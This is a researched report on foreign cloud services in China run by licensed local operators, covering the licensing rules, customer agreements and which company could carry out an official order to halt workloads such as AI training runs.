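# Foreign Cloud Services in China Run by Licensed Local Partners, and Who Would Carry Out an Order to Halt Them

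## What a partner-run cloud is and who takes part in it

Amazon, Microsoft and Apple all sell cloud services in mainland China under their own brands, but Chinese companies run them. China treats public cloud as a telecom business, which requires a licence that foreign-owned companies have mostly been unable to get. In each case, a Chinese company (the licensed operator) therefore holds the licence, signs the contract with the customer and runs the service. The American company (the technology supplier) provides the software, the brand and the expertise. This is why the services have official names such as "Microsoft Azure operated by 21Vianet".

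For most customers, the split affects only paperwork. It becomes important if a Chinese authority issues a halt order, a binding instruction to stop a computing job, a customer's account or a whole service. The company that officials approach may not be the one able to carry out the order, because the local partner holds the licence, the foreign company that wrote the software has none, and a third party may own the building.

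### What a cloud provider does

A cloud provider fills data centers with computers and rents them out over a network. China Briefing's *China's Cloud Computing Market* (2022) reproduces a 2016 definition from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, an official research institute. The key word in the definition is "self-service", which means that customers obtain and manage computing resources themselves, as they need them, without an employee of the provider handling the request.

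Software does that work instead. A customer who wants ten machines clicks in a web console or sends a command. The request goes to the control plane, the software that starts, changes and stops a cloud's machines, networks and accounts. The control plane checks the customer's credentials and spending limits, finds physical servers with spare capacity, and starts ten virtual machines on them, each a part of a server that behaves like a separate computer. It then attaches storage and a network address and starts metering use. After that, the customer's program mostly runs without the control plane. If the control plane failed briefly, customers could not start anything new, but most of what was already running would continue.

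A workload is whatever the customer runs on the rented machines, such as a payroll database, the training of an AI model, or a chatbot for the public. What it means to stop one depends on the workload. A large training run keeps many chips working in step for days or weeks and saves its progress at intervals. An abrupt halt loses the work done since the last save, but the owner can resume later, or elsewhere if the saved files are still accessible. A chatbot has effectively stopped once its users can't reach it, even if the machines behind it are still running. Stopping a workload doesn't delete its stored data, and as long as that data survives, the authority can reverse its decision.

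### Four levels for stopping a workload

The mildest intervention is for the provider to suspend the customer's account, so that the customer can no longer log in or give commands. This affects only that customer, provided that the operator knows which account belongs to whom. In China, the operator does know. AWS tells customers of its China regions (a region is a group of data centers that a provider runs as one unit) that they must register under their real names, with a Chinese business licence and the identity document of a contact person. The operator can therefore match an order against a named company to an account fairly easily. But machines that are already running when the account is suspended stay on until a person or an automatic rule shuts them down.

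The provider's own administrators can use the control plane to stop one virtual machine, all of one customer's machines, or every machine in a region, because they have, or can give themselves, rights that override the customer's. They can also block new starts while leaving running machines alone. No other level of the system offers this range of options. Using it requires working administrator rights and a way to tell which machines the order covers. Both are harder to get in a partner-run cloud than in an ordinary one, because one company operates a system that another company designed. Switching off the control plane itself would be a poor way to obey a halt order, since running workloads would continue.

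Cutting the network connection is a cruder method, though Chinese operators already control connections every day. A public website in China needs a filing with the authorities, and Sinnet and NWCD, the two companies that run AWS's regions there, must check that filing before they open the standard web ports (80, 8080 and 443), which are shut by default. Closing the ports again would take a website or chatbot offline within moments, but it would do little to a training run, which needs hardly any outside contact once its data has arrived. The telecom carriers can also cut connections. Sinnet and NWCD buy their links from the big Chinese carriers, and AWS notes that every cross-border connection is provided by or through China Telecom, China Unicom or China Mobile. An authority that wanted to take a region off the internet could go to the carriers without involving the operator.

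Finally, technicians can shut down servers, pull cables or open the breakers for a data hall, and no software permission can prevent them. This stops everything running on that equipment, including the workloads of customers the order does not mention, and may damage storage systems that are not shut down in the right sequence. Cutting grid power is not enough, because data centers have batteries and generators to keep them running, so people have to act on site. Each of the two AWS regions in China has three availability zones, AWS's term for groups of data centers that can fail independently. Shutting down a whole region this way would require crews at three or more groups of sites.

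### The companies and the regulator

This report covers four services. *Amazon Web Services in China* gives the launch dates of AWS's two regions there. Azure opened commercially in 2014, and Apple handed its mainland iCloud service to a Chinese operator in 2018.

| Service | Licensed operator | Technology supplier | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS China (Beijing) Region | Beijing Sinnet Technology (Sinnet) | Amazon | September 2016 |
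| AWS China (Ningxia) Region | Ningxia Western Cloud Data Technology (NWCD) | Amazon | December 2017 |
| Azure in China | Shanghai Blue Cloud Technology (21Vianet) | Microsoft | March 2014 |
| iCloud in mainland China | GCBD, a company in Guizhou province | Apple | February 2018 |

iCloud is the odd one out. It stores the photos, backups and messages of people who own Apple devices, and nobody rents machines from it to train a model. A halt order there would concern a service or a user's account. Questions about AI workloads concern AWS and Azure.

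The licensed operators Sinnet and NWCD verify customers' identities, bill them in yuan and are responsible for the security of the underlying systems. Microsoft describes Azure in China as a physically separate cloud operated independently by Shanghai Blue Cloud, a wholly owned subsidiary of Beijing 21Vianet Broadband Data Center, and enterprise customers sign their agreement with 21Vianet. These descriptions come from the companies themselves, which have strong reason to stress the operator's independence because the legality of the arrangement depends on it. They are good evidence of who has the formal duty to act on an order, but weaker evidence of who has the skill and passwords to do so.

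Two companies operate AWS's regions in mainland China. According to AWS's *Amazon Web Services China Regions*, a single China account gives access to the Beijing region, the Ningxia region or both, but customers need a separate agreement with each operator. If Sinnet, which operates the Beijing region, received an order to suspend a customer that also had machines in Ningxia, its duty would cover the machines in Beijing, though the same account would also give access to the region the other company runs. Accounts for AWS's regions outside mainland China are separate, so suspending one does not by itself affect the China account, or vice versa.

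The technology supplier also has subsidiaries in China, which are easy to overlook because they formally operate nothing. AWS has business development managers, consultants, solution architects and round-the-clock support engineers for customers of the China regions. It tells foreign companies entering China that "Global and China AWS work as ONE team." A customer could have a contract with Sinnet but deal mostly with Amazon's staff. The subsidiary matters for a halt order because its engineers may know the system better than the operator's do, and because they work in China, where officials can visit them as they could not in Seattle.

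It is less clear who owns the buildings. AWS says both regions combine the operator's own infrastructure with AWS's cloud technology, but "infrastructure" could mean the data hall itself or only the servers in a rented one. Renting is common in China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which surveyed more than 1,000 facilities, found that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and the country's largest tenant, rents nearly all the capacity it uses, and that the state-owned telecom carriers own a third of the national total. The landlords it discusses include VNET, formerly 21Vianet, the group to which Azure's operator belongs. A landlord controls doors, cooling and electricity but normally has no control over accounts or virtual machines, so it could only be ordered to shut equipment off wholesale.

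The customer can also stop its own workloads. The AWS regions in China accept only organisations as customers, and a foreign company needs either a legal entity in China or a local partner to use them. Officials who know whose workload they want stopped can therefore order a company in China to shut it down. They need the cloud operator when the customer refuses, when they do not know who the customer is, or when the order covers many customers at once.

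The regulator of partner-run clouds is the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the central government ministry that licenses and supervises telecom businesses. Its communications administration in each province handles much of the routine supervision, so an operator's first contact is often with provincial officials. MIIT has power over the operator because the operator cannot lawfully do business without a licence. It has less power over the technology supplier, which does not hold the licence. Other authorities, including the police and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which oversees online content and data, have their own powers over networks and the companies that run them.

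### How much computing is at stake

Partner-run foreign clouds are small by the standards of the Chinese market. The research firm Omdia estimates that spending on cloud infrastructure in mainland China came to $14.7 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. Alibaba had 37% of it, Huawei 17% and Tencent 10%. The remaining 36%, or about $5.3 billion, went to all other providers, including AWS and Azure, for which Omdia did not give separate figures.

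AppInChina's *Cloud Provider Index* (2026) gives the one recent figure for AWS's share of the Chinese cloud market, 5.8%. However, it lists AWS's revenue as $519 million, which is only 3.5% of the $14.7 billion total market implied by its figures for Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. One of the two AWS numbers is probably left over from an earlier edition. The index doesn't list Azure separately but includes it in a remainder with Inspur and other small providers, which comes to a little over 4% of the market after subtracting JD Cloud's revenue. Even if AWS has 5.8% and Azure makes up that whole remainder, the two together have about a tenth of Chinese cloud spending, and the true figure is likely lower.

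As early as 2021, the South China Morning Post's *AWS made cloud computing services mainstream, but it still hasn't cracked China* noted that market reports barely mentioned AWS's Chinese business. The newspaper belongs to Alibaba, the market leader in China. Worldwide, by contrast, Amazon still led in the third quarter of 2026, when cloud spending reached $168 billion, according to Synergy Research Group data reported in Haranas (2026), *Cloud Market Share Q3*.

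Domestic companies also dominate in AI. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan valued China's market for "full-stack" AI cloud services at 58.13 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than double the year before, according to 金融界's *机构：阿里云占中国全栈AI云服务市场份额42%* (2026). Alibaba took 42%, followed by ByteDance's Volcano Engine, Baidu, Tencent and SenseTime. No foreign brand was in the top five.

A halt order to the operators of partner-run clouds such as AWS and Azure would probably reach a smaller share of China's computing than those clouds' share of spending suggests. Cloud revenue counts only what outside customers rent, and big technology companies also run enormous workloads for themselves. AppInChina gives Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, 4% of the cloud market, while Everlyn and colleagues estimate that ByteDance as a whole occupies roughly a fifth of the country's data center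 capacity, which they put at over 24 gigawatts.

AWS's mainland cloud business is small, but the company keeps adding AI products to both of its regions there. According to IT168's *亚马逊云科技宣布在华三大能力升级 助力全球化企业智赢AI时代* (2026), the regions now offer AI infrastructure, models from other companies and tools for building AI agents, and have gained 277 new services and features so far this year. The report, which relays a company announcement, shows that customers can run AI workloads under Sinnet and NWCD but gives no figures for how many do.

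Companies with cross-border business favoured AWS, an analyst at the research firm IDC told the South China Morning Post in 2021. A halt order would therefore affect them disproportionately. More recently, IDC has found that AWS and Azure are still strong among Chinese companies expanding abroad, a market it says has been growing by more than 30% a year. Much of those companies' computing runs in data centers outside mainland China, under ordinary global accounts. Sinnet, NWCD and 21Vianet do not run those machines, so an order addressed to them would not stop that computing.

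## The licence rules that keep foreign companies from running clouds in China

Several rules in combination, rather than any single provision, keep foreign companies from getting the licence that a public cloud in China needs. People who know only the 50 per cent limit on foreign shareholdings tend to be wrong about whether a foreign company can get the licence.

### What the licence covers

China's most basic telecom rules are the Telecommunications Regulations, which the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued in 2000. China still has no telecom law above them. MIIT and two other agencies promised in November 2026 to push for one, according to Yicai's *三部门：稳妥有序推进增值电信业务扩大对外开放试点* (2026).

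A company needs a licence for each type of telecom service it sells. A company selling value-added services in two or more provinces applies to MIIT, while one selling in a single province applies to the communications administration there, according to the law firm Han Kun in *风起“云”涌，互联网数据中心（IDC）不可不说的“秘密”（二）*. The licence lists the types of service, the area they cover and the location of the machine rooms.

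The types come from MIIT's *Classification Catalogue of Telecommunications Services (Version 2015)*. Internet data center services are category B11, and lawyers call the permit to sell them an IDC licence. A B11 business houses and maintains customers' servers in its machine rooms, or rents out servers, databases and storage space. It may also lease communication lines and bandwidth as an agent. The operator must provide the machine rooms and supporting facilities and have security controls.

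The 2015 edition, which took effect on 1 March 2016, added public cloud to category B11 under the name internet resource collaboration services (IRCS). An IRCS provider uses data center equipment to let customers store data or develop, deploy and run internet applications over a network. Customers share these resources, can access them at any time, and can use more as their needs grow.

Before that, cloud services were largely unregulated, according to *How China's Draft Regulations Will Control Cloud Services*, by Covington & Burling lawyers Stratford, Chen and Luo (2016). But IDC licences already existed, and Microsoft had been selling Azure through a Chinese operator for two years. *China tightens regulatory net for multinational cloud operators* (Jo, 2016) reported that the new catalogue pushed Microsoft and IBM to make sure their partners met its requirements. A partner with an IDC licence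 might not meet them, because regulators note on the licence whether it excludes IRCS or covers only IRCS. A company may therefore be licensed to rent out server racks but not to sell cloud services.

Lawyers disagreed about whether IRCS includes the plain rental of virtual machines, which is mostly what a customer needs to train an AI model. Stratford and colleagues thought the definition could cover it. Milner, Sun and McKenzie (2017), in *China Looks to Tighten the Regulation of Cloud Services*, doubted this but expected MIIT to treat such rental as an ordinary data center service, which requires an IDC licence anyway. A later guideline on protecting data center customers' data, *互联网数据中心客户数据安全保护实施指引* (2025), leaves little doubt that AI work belongs in category B11. It divides the IDC business into server hosting, data storage and data computing, and lists model training and scheduling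 computing power under data computing.

The licence is not especially hard for a Chinese company to qualify for. *Breaking barriers*, a 2025 guide from the law firm White & Case, puts the minimum registered capital at 10 million yuan for a nationwide business and 1 million yuan for a business in one province. The applicant also needs suitable staff, premises and equipment, and officials inspect the site. A foreign company could easily meet these requirements, but the ownership rules have kept foreign companies out.

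### Why the 50 per cent cap did not apply to cloud

News reports often describe the old ownership rule as a 50 per cent cap, but that was only part of the rule. *China courts foreign firms with telecoms opening as US tightens curbs* (Jiang, 2026) reported that China had lifted such a cap when it began letting wholly foreign-owned companies offer data center and other telecom services in pilot zones. City News Service's *MNCs join pilot program for value-added telecom services* (2024) gave the same figure. Under that cap alone, Amazon could have owned half of the company that runs its Beijing region.

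The cap on foreign ownership appears in the rules on foreign-invested telecom enterprises, which are telecom companies with foreign shareholders. Han Kun lawyers 卢 and 李 (2024) explain in *《关于开展增值电信业务扩大对外开放试点工作的通告》快评* that the 2022 revision of these rules kept the cap at 50 per cent for value-added telecom companies, unless the state provides otherwise. The revision also dropped the requirement that the main foreign shareholder have a good record and experience in the business, which made it much easier for companies with purely financial investors to get a licence.

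The cap matters only for services that foreigners may enter at all. The negative list, the national list of industries in which foreign investors face special limits, determines which services those are. The Beijing Municipal Government's English text, *Special Administrative Measures (Negative List) for Foreign Investment Access (2024 Edition)* (2024), limits foreign investors to the telecom services that China opened under its commitments to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which it joined in 2001. In value-added services, they may hold at most 50 per cent of a company, except in a few services such as e-commerce and call centers, which have no cap.

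Data center services fail the first condition. 卢 and 李 write that China's WTO commitments do not include them, so foreign investors may not invest in them directly or indirectly. The ban also covers cloud services because IRCS is part of the same category. Under the negative list, officials must refuse to handle a licence application or company registration from a foreign investor who does not meet the list's conditions.

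The law firm Morrison & Foerster describes the rule in the same way in *China Pilots Relaxed Foreign Ownership Limits for Data Center*, saying that a B11 licence was generally unavailable to a company with any foreign investment. The best confirmation comes from Wang Zhiqin, deputy director of MIIT's own research institute, who said that foreign companies from outside Hong Kong and Macau previously had no access to either IDC or IRCS (cited in Zhu, 2024, *China Lifts Foreign Ownership Caps on Some Telecom Services*).

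The 50 per cent figure in the press probably comes from related services. The pilot programme that began in 2024 opened several services at once, and the old limit for some of them was 50 per cent. The table combines the summaries by 卢 and 李 and by Morrison & Foerster.

| Service | Category | Foreign ownership allowed before the 2024 pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers and cloud | B11 | None, except for qualified Hong Kong and Macau investors and in Hainan |
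| Content delivery networks, which keep copies of content close to users | B12 | None, with the same exceptions |
| Online data and transaction processing | B21 | 100% for e-commerce platforms, otherwise up to 50% |
| Information services | B25 | Up to 50% in most cases |

In 2017 Milner and colleagues, also at Morrison & Foerster, interpreted the rules on foreign-invested telecom enterprises to mean that a company was eligible for an IDC licence if foreigners held no more than half of it. But they knew of no case in which MIIT had given such a company a licence. The 2024 negative list leaves less room for their interpretation, but under either interpretation these companies were shut out in practice.

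Outside the pilot areas, the closure still applies. MLex's *China to further cut foreign investment negative list in 2026-2030 plan* (2026) quotes an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, one of the two bodies that interpret the foreign investment negative list, who put the list at 29 entries in March 2026. The official promised further cuts and better market access in services, including telecoms, by 2030.

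### The exceptions, and why a joint venture rarely helped

Hong Kong and Macau each have a trade agreement with the mainland, called a Closer Economic Partnership Arrangement, that overrides the negative list where its terms are more generous. Under these agreements, a Hong Kong or Macau investor may own up to 50 per cent of a company with an IDC licence anywhere on the mainland. The investor must hold a certificate from its home authorities that it qualifies as a local service provider. Stratford and colleagues found that approvals were hard to obtain even for investors who qualified. Milner and colleagues called such joint ventures relatively rare and were unsure whether they could get a licence that covered IRCS. Without IRCS coverage, a joint venture could run a data center but not sell cloud services from it.

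Hainan, the island province in the far south, has had a more generous rule since February 2021. A foreign investor may own all of a data center business there if the company and its equipment are in Hainan and its customers are either in Hainan or outside China. That excludes almost the entire mainland market. The State Council can also exempt foreign investments from the negative list, but only for one investor at a time.

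In many industries, a foreign company that may not own a Chinese business outright forms a joint venture with a local partner. In cloud computing, this would usually have put the partner's licence at risk. If a Chinese company with an IDC licence had sold Amazon a tenth of its shares, it would have become a company with foreign investment, which, according to Morrison & Foerster, could not normally hold the licence. An American supplier was therefore safest owning no shares in its Chinese operator, which could then keep its licence and still use the supplier's technology.

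### Commercial cooperation

Before 2024, Microsoft and AWS could develop their business in China only by partnering with local companies, according to Simmons & Simmons' *China to lift foreign investment limit in value-added telecom services* (2024). Lawyers call the usual form of partnership "commercial cooperation". According to White & Case, the foreign company signs an agreement with a Chinese company that holds an IDC licence, licenses its brand to that company and provides technical support. The Chinese company supplies the cloud service to customers, and the foreign company receives its share of the revenue as licence or service fees.

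The agreement can give the foreign company a great deal of influence over the service. Milner and colleagues write that it typically has some contractual control over the service packages on offer, marketing, quality control, the choice of hardware and software, and data. To a customer, they write, the result is essentially indistinguishable from the foreign company's service elsewhere. But the foreign company has no vote in the company that operates the service, so it cannot outvote or dismiss the operator's managers if they decide to obey a halt order. It can only rely on the contract and on its partner's need for its technology.

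### Control by contract

The other workaround is the variable interest entity (VIE), which lets a foreign investor control a Chinese company without owning its shares. White & Case says VIEs are widespread in the data center business, particularly among companies listed on foreign stock exchanges.

The investor sets up a wholly owned subsidiary in China. This subsidiary typically owns the buildings and equipment, which do not require an IDC licence. A separate company, whose shares belong to Chinese founders or people acting for them, obtains the licence and leases the buildings and equipment from the subsidiary. Proxy agreements let the investor exercise the shareholders' rights in the licensed company, and leases and technical service agreements move much of that company's income to the subsidiary.

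In both workarounds, a Chinese company formally holds the licence, but a halt order would work differently in each. In a VIE, the licence holder answers to the foreign investor, whose subsidiary owns the machines. Officials could therefore also approach the subsidiary, which could shut the machines down. In commercial cooperation, the licence holder is a separate business whose owners have their own reasons to stay on good terms with the regulator.

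A VIE is also fragile, because if the Chinese shareholders stopped cooperating, the investor would have to enforce contracts designed to get around the ownership rules. White & Case consider neither workaround as effective as direct ownership. 卢 and 李 expect that some companies in the pilot areas will no longer need to rely on contracts for control.

### The draft cloud notice of November 2016

A licence holder that leaves everything to its foreign partner has in effect lent out its licence. Chinese regulators had worried about this for years. Milner and colleagues point to a 2006 notice from MIIT's predecessor that used similar language about leasing and transferring licences. In November 2016 MIIT published a draft notice that would have applied the principle to cloud partnerships in detail, and invited comments until 24 December. It would have been the ministry's first regulation specific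 to cloud computing, according to China Law & Practice's *Clearer skies for foreign cloud services in China* (2016).

The draft required the operator to sign contracts with customers directly and barred the foreign partner from signing any contract with them. Milner and colleagues thought this ban might cover even software licences. The operator could not sell the service under the partner's trademark alone, though a name such as "Microsoft Azure operated by 21Vianet", which Microsoft's partner was already using, would presumably have been allowed. The draft also required operators to report their partnerships to MIIT and barred them from illegally giving the partner users' personal information or network data.

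The draft did not make it easier for foreign companies to enter the market. Hunton's *China Publishes Regulations Regarding Cloud Services* explains that foreign investors who wanted to operate cloud services themselves would have had to set up a foreign-invested telecom enterprise and obtain a licence, which MIIT was granting to almost no one.

Lawyers disagreed about how much the draft would damage existing partnerships. Stratford and colleagues read it as forbidding an operator from providing its partner with resources, premises or facilities, and concluded that most if not all partnerships would probably need restructuring. Milner and colleagues thought it banned such help only for illegal telecom operations. They considered partnerships most at risk if the Chinese company provided little more than a name and a signature, and thought the draft at least made clearer which models were safe.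 In January 2017, MIIT likewise said it wanted to give companies more certainty by defining what they must not do, according to the European Chamber's *Meeting with MIIT on Notice on Regulating the Operation Behaviour* (2017).

The draft would also have required operators to register customers under their real names, supervise what customers did on the platform and report unlawful use. An operator that wanted to close its service would have had to give MIIT and all users at least three months' notice. The notice period would have protected customers from a sudden commercial exit, but there is no sign that MIIT meant it to delay an official order.

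MIIT does not appear to have adopted the draft. *Circular on Regulating Operating Acts in the Cloud Service Market* (Mok, 2017) still listed it as a draft on 21 February 2017, two months after the comment period ended. Guides to the restrictions on foreign data center and cloud businesses, written by Morrison & Foerster, Han Kun and White & Case in 2024 and 2025, don't mention it, although a final version would have been central to their subject. This evidence is indirect, since none of the guides reports that MIIT withdrew the draft. The draft shows what the ministry wanted from cloud partnerships in 2016, but it can't be relied on as a binding rule on contracts or branding.

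### The January 2017 notice

A second document, a notice MIIT issued on 17 January 2017 on cleaning up the market for internet access services, did take effect. China Justice Observer's *Notice on Cleaning Up and Regulating the Internet Access Service Market* lists it as valid and applicable nationwide. An English translation, MIIT's *Improving and Regulating the Internet Services Market* (2017), shows that it covers data centers, internet access and content delivery networks. Companies that already held an IDC licence but had moved into newer services had until the end of 2017 to obtain the licence those services required.

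The notice has no rule about trademarks, and none that expressly says who must sign a customer's contract. But it treats selling data center services without a licence as unlawful, so a foreign company without one would still be acting unlawfully if it sold mainland cloud services in its own name. It also bans licence holders from leasing, transferring or otherwise providing their licence or the resources that go with it to an unlicensed company for unlawful telecom operations. The ban expressly covers arrangements that the parties call technical collaborations.

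The notice is strictest about network resources. Telecom carriers must refuse IP addresses and bandwidth to anyone who wants them for a data center business but lacks the licence. A licensed operator may not use network infrastructure, IP addresses or bandwidth from an unlicensed company, and may not sublet its own to another company for data center or internet access services. Amazon and Microsoft therefore cannot supply their own connections to a partner's cloud in China. The rule on infrastructure may help explain why Amazon sold equipment to Sinnet in November 2017, a few weeks before the year-end deadline. However, Data Center Knowledge's *AWS Announces New China Region, but AWS Isn’t the Provider* records only a general statement from AWS that the sale was necessary to comply with Chinese law.

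Cross-border links face a similar restriction. Companies may lease dedicated international lines for their own internal use, but may not use them to connect to data centers or business platforms, in China or abroad, in order to run a telecom business. The technology supplier therefore cannot lawfully build a private line from its home network into the Chinese cloud and offer services over it. The notice is less clear on whether the supplier's engineers may use a leased line for maintenance, since that could count as internal use.

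The penalties for breaking these rules take effect slowly. Regulators first order the company to correct the violation. If the violation is major, they fail the company in its annual licence review, enter the violation in its credit record and refuse to renew its licence when it expires. A company with such a record may not take new customers, but the regulator must order it to keep serving existing ones. MIIT's ordinary licence penalties would therefore leave existing workloads running, and an authority that wanted to stop them would need to issue a separate order.

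New applicants for an IDC licence must also build systems to register websites, IP addresses and domain names, manage network resources and maintain information security, and these systems must pass an assessment. A licensed operator should therefore be able to trace a public website or chatbot to the equipment behind it without asking its foreign supplier. A training run with no public address would be harder to find this way, and the operator would have to rely on its customer accounts.

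The ban on lending licences also limits how an operator can respond to a halt order. If Sinnet told officials that only Amazon's engineers could stop a workload, it would come close to admitting that Amazon was running the service on Sinnet's licence. An operator therefore has a strong incentive to make sure it can stop workloads itself, or at least to assure the regulator that it can.

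## Amazon Web Services under Sinnet and Western Cloud Data

AWS first ran a limited service of its own in Beijing. It then transferred its customers to Sinnet, sold hardware to Sinnet, and opened a second region under another operator, Western Cloud Data (NWCD). Amazon kept the software throughout.

### From a limited preview to a licensed operator

AWS began operating in China in 2014 without an IDC licence. *Amazon Sells AWS Assets in China to Comply With Chinese Law* (Jiang, 2017) reports that it therefore offered only a limited preview and never launched its full business. The Beijing Communications Administration, MIIT's local branch, told AWS to suspend operations and correct its business because it lacked the necessary qualifications.

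Jiang does not date the notice. AWS cannot have stopped permanently, because it still had customers to transfer in the summer of 2016. But the regulator was evidently willing to address the American company directly while that company ran the service.

Sinnet already supplied data center services and internet access and billed for them, while Amazon provided and billed for the computing and software. Sinnet took over all of this on 1 August 2016. Amazon Web Services (2016) told customers that Sinnet would replace it as the other party to every customer agreement, including existing ones, and would bill them and offer support. Amazon would continue to provide "technology, guidance, and expertise". AWS gives September 2016, just after this handover, as the launch date of the Beijing region.

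Amazon promised customers the same prices and the same service. They would see a new logo on the bill, a new bank account for payments and a single tax invoice from Sinnet. The customer agreement would stay much the same, apart from changes to reflect new regulations. Amazon said the handover was meant to comply with telecom rules that "continue to evolve".

Sinnet may have taken over little of the actual work. Jiang cites media reports that Sinnet provided only a computer room and took no direct part in operations, while Amazon kept 90 per cent of the income and paid Sinnet the other 10 per cent as rent. Amazon had not confirmed this, and a telecom analyst told Jiang's publication, Yicai, that the two companies had not agreed how to split the profits. If the reports were right, the partnership came close to licence lending, which MIIT had banned in January 2017.

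### The sale of the Beijing hardware

On 13 November 2017, Sinnet announced that it would buy operating assets from Amazon in stages for up to 2 billion yuan, then about $300 million. Some observers concluded that AWS was leaving China. AWS replied the next day that it was selling only equipment in Beijing. It explained that Chinese law did not allow foreign companies to own or operate certain technologies or to provide cloud services.

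Sinnet gave a different reason, saying the purchase would improve the service's security and quality. Unnamed insiders told Yicai that the sale was meant to help Sinnet qualify for a cloud licence. The insiders' explanation best fits the requirement that a B11 operator provide its own facilities, and MIIT's year-end deadline.

Analysts at CITIC Securities, a Chinese investment bank, expected Sinnet to move from renting out rack space to supplying hardware, energy and bandwidth, perhaps for a larger share of income. In this forecast, as Jiang reports it, Sinnet would still be supplying infrastructure for AWS's operations in China, and nothing in it suggests that Sinnet's staff would take over the software.

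The sale probably made Sinnet the owner of most of the hardware then in the Beijing region. Sinnet may not own every machine there today, because the 2 billion yuan was a maximum, the transfer was to happen in stages, and the region has added equipment since. Sinnet is listed in Shenzhen. The deal required Amazon to sell equipment, not to take a stake in Sinnet.

### A second operator in Ningxia

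Amazon planned a data center in Ningxia, in north-western China, well before it had an operator for one. Jiang reports that AWS and the Ningxia government agreed on the project three years before the Beijing sale. It was to cost between $1.5 billion and $2.5 billion, have three computer rooms in the first phase, and be ready in 2016. The site, in the city of Zhongwei, was still not operating in November 2017, and Jiang thought policy restrictions might be the reason.

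The Ningxia region opened on 13 December 2017 with NWCD as its operator. Amazon Web Services (2017) described NWCD as a licensed data center and cloud company founded in 2015, and said NWCD and Sinnet were separate companies working together. AWS stressed that its Chinese partners ran both regions separately from its other regions. In a later post on its website, AWS said both operators held the telecom licences they needed.

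Ownership is much less clear in Ningxia than in Beijing. AWS did not name NWCD's shareholders when it announced the partnership. The licence rules of the time should have barred foreign shareholders from NWCD, except possibly investors from Hong Kong or Macau, so a direct Amazon stake is very unlikely. AWS did not announce a sale of hardware either. NWCD may have bought the machines from the start, or Amazon may have paid for some of them under its original plan.

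For a halt order, access to the machines matters more than ownership, because an operator that can enter the machine rooms can switch off rented servers as easily as its own. The customer agreements define the "Amazon Web Services China Network" as the data center facilities, servers, networking equipment and host software in China that are within the operator's control, without mentioning who owns them. A clause on losing a technology partner recognizes that a third party could be providing the hardware or facilities.

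### What the customer agreements allow

Sinnet and NWCD, which calls itself Western Cloud Data in its agreement, publish almost identical agreements, both last updated on 13 January 2025 (Sinnet, 2025; Western Cloud Data, 2025). Chinese law governs both, and the Chinese text prevails over the English translation.

Clause 1.1 makes the operator responsible for the service. The operator runs the service and provides it to the customer, while Amazon's companies, which the agreements call "Technical Providers", develop and maintain the technology. The technical provider is Amazon Connect Technology Services (Beijing) in Sinnet's agreement and Amazon Cloud Technology Services (Ningxia) in NWCD's, each with its affiliates. None of these companies is a party to either agreement, so a customer whose workload Sinnet halted would have no claim against Amazon under Sinnet's agreement, even if an Amazon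 engineer had helped stop the machines.

In clause 1.4, the operator promises not to look at the customer's data except as necessary to provide the service, and not to disclose it or move it out of the China network. The operator may still do any of these things if necessary to comply with the law, "China Compliance Procedures" or requests from authorities. A request is enough, even without a court order or formal decision. The operator must tell the customer about a legal requirement or order unless the law, the procedures or an official request forbids it.

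The agreement counts the results of a customer's computing as customer data, which would include a trained AI model and the files saved during training. Officials trying to find out what a workload was doing could therefore ask the operator to examine these files. But customers may encrypt their data, and clause 1.4 does not give the operator the means to read it.

Section 12 defines "China Compliance Procedures" broadly as any compliance procedures that Chinese law requires for the services, and the operator may modify them "in our sole discretion in accordance with applicable law". The definition does not name any law, agency or procedure, so new licensing or registration requirements for AI could become part of the contract without an amendment. The operator could not use the definition to invent a requirement with no legal basis, although clause 1.4 separately covers official requests.

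Under clause 4.1(a), the operator may suspend a customer immediately on notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use breaks the law or does not comply with these procedures. Notice need not cause much delay, because it can be an email, which takes effect when the operator sends it, or a post on the AWS China website.

The clause is harder to apply when the customer has done nothing wrong. Suppose officials ordered a temporary pause in all large AI training runs. The clause does not list an official request as a ground for suspension. But a customer who kept training after a binding order would probably be breaking the law, and the operator may also suspend use that could expose it to liability. Either ground would probably be enough to justify suspension.

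A suspension can also spread from one region to the other. Clause 4.1(d) lets each operator suspend a customer whose use of the same account is suspended in the other region, and clause 4.2 lets the operators tell each other about suspensions. NWCD could therefore act on Sinnet's suspension without receiving an order of its own. The clause does not require it to do so, however, so officials who wanted to be sure of stopping a customer in both regions would still need to contact both companies.

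Ending the contract is a harsher step. Clause 5.2(b)(ii)(C) lets the operator do so immediately on notice in order to comply with the law or an official request, even if the customer has broken no rule. The other operator may then also end its agreement with that customer.

| Operator's action | Clause | Notice | Customer's stored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a customer | 4.1 | Immediate | No provision for deletion because of the suspension |
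| End a contract because of an official request | 5.2(b)(ii)(C) | Immediate | No guaranteed period to retrieve it |
| End a contract for any other reason it chooses | 5.2(a) | At least 30 days | Normally kept for 30 days after the contract ends |
| Withdraw a service because of an official request | 1.5 | As much as is reasonably practicable | No specific provision |

The operator treats data differently after a suspension than after a termination, and the difference could matter a great deal to a company training a model. After a suspension, the company could resume training from its last saved files once the operator restored access. If the operator ended the contract at an official request, the agreement would not require the operator to keep those files at all. An authority that wanted a reversible pause would do better to request a suspension and explicitly ask the operator to keep the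 data.

The operator faces little legal risk from its customers if it obeys an order to halt the service. Clause 11.3 excuses failures that result from government orders beyond the operator's reasonable control. Other clauses exclude liability for lost profits and unavailable services, and generally limit any remaining damages to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. These limits also protect Amazon's companies, although those companies are not parties to the agreement.

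### The VPN instruction of August 2017

In August 2017, a year after the handover in Beijing, Sinnet told AWS customers to remove unapproved virtual private networks (VPNs) from their machines. This is the one well-documented case of an operator passing an official demand on to AWS customers. A VPN is an encrypted connection that can carry traffic past China's internet filters, and a customer can easily set one up on a rented virtual machine.

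Sinnet cited MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, the national police ministry, and warned that it could shut down the services of customers who did not comply. The New York Times reported at the time that Amazon replied that Sinnet was responsible for making sure its customers in China followed local law. Amazon added that Sinnet had sent the notice to remind them of their obligations.

Both companies acted as the contracts suggested they would. Sinnet sent the ministries' demand to customers under its own name, and Amazon treated it as Sinnet's business, even though Amazon had not yet sold its Beijing hardware. The services Sinnet threatened to shut down therefore ran at least partly on Amazon's machines, so Sinnet did not need to own the equipment to make the threat.

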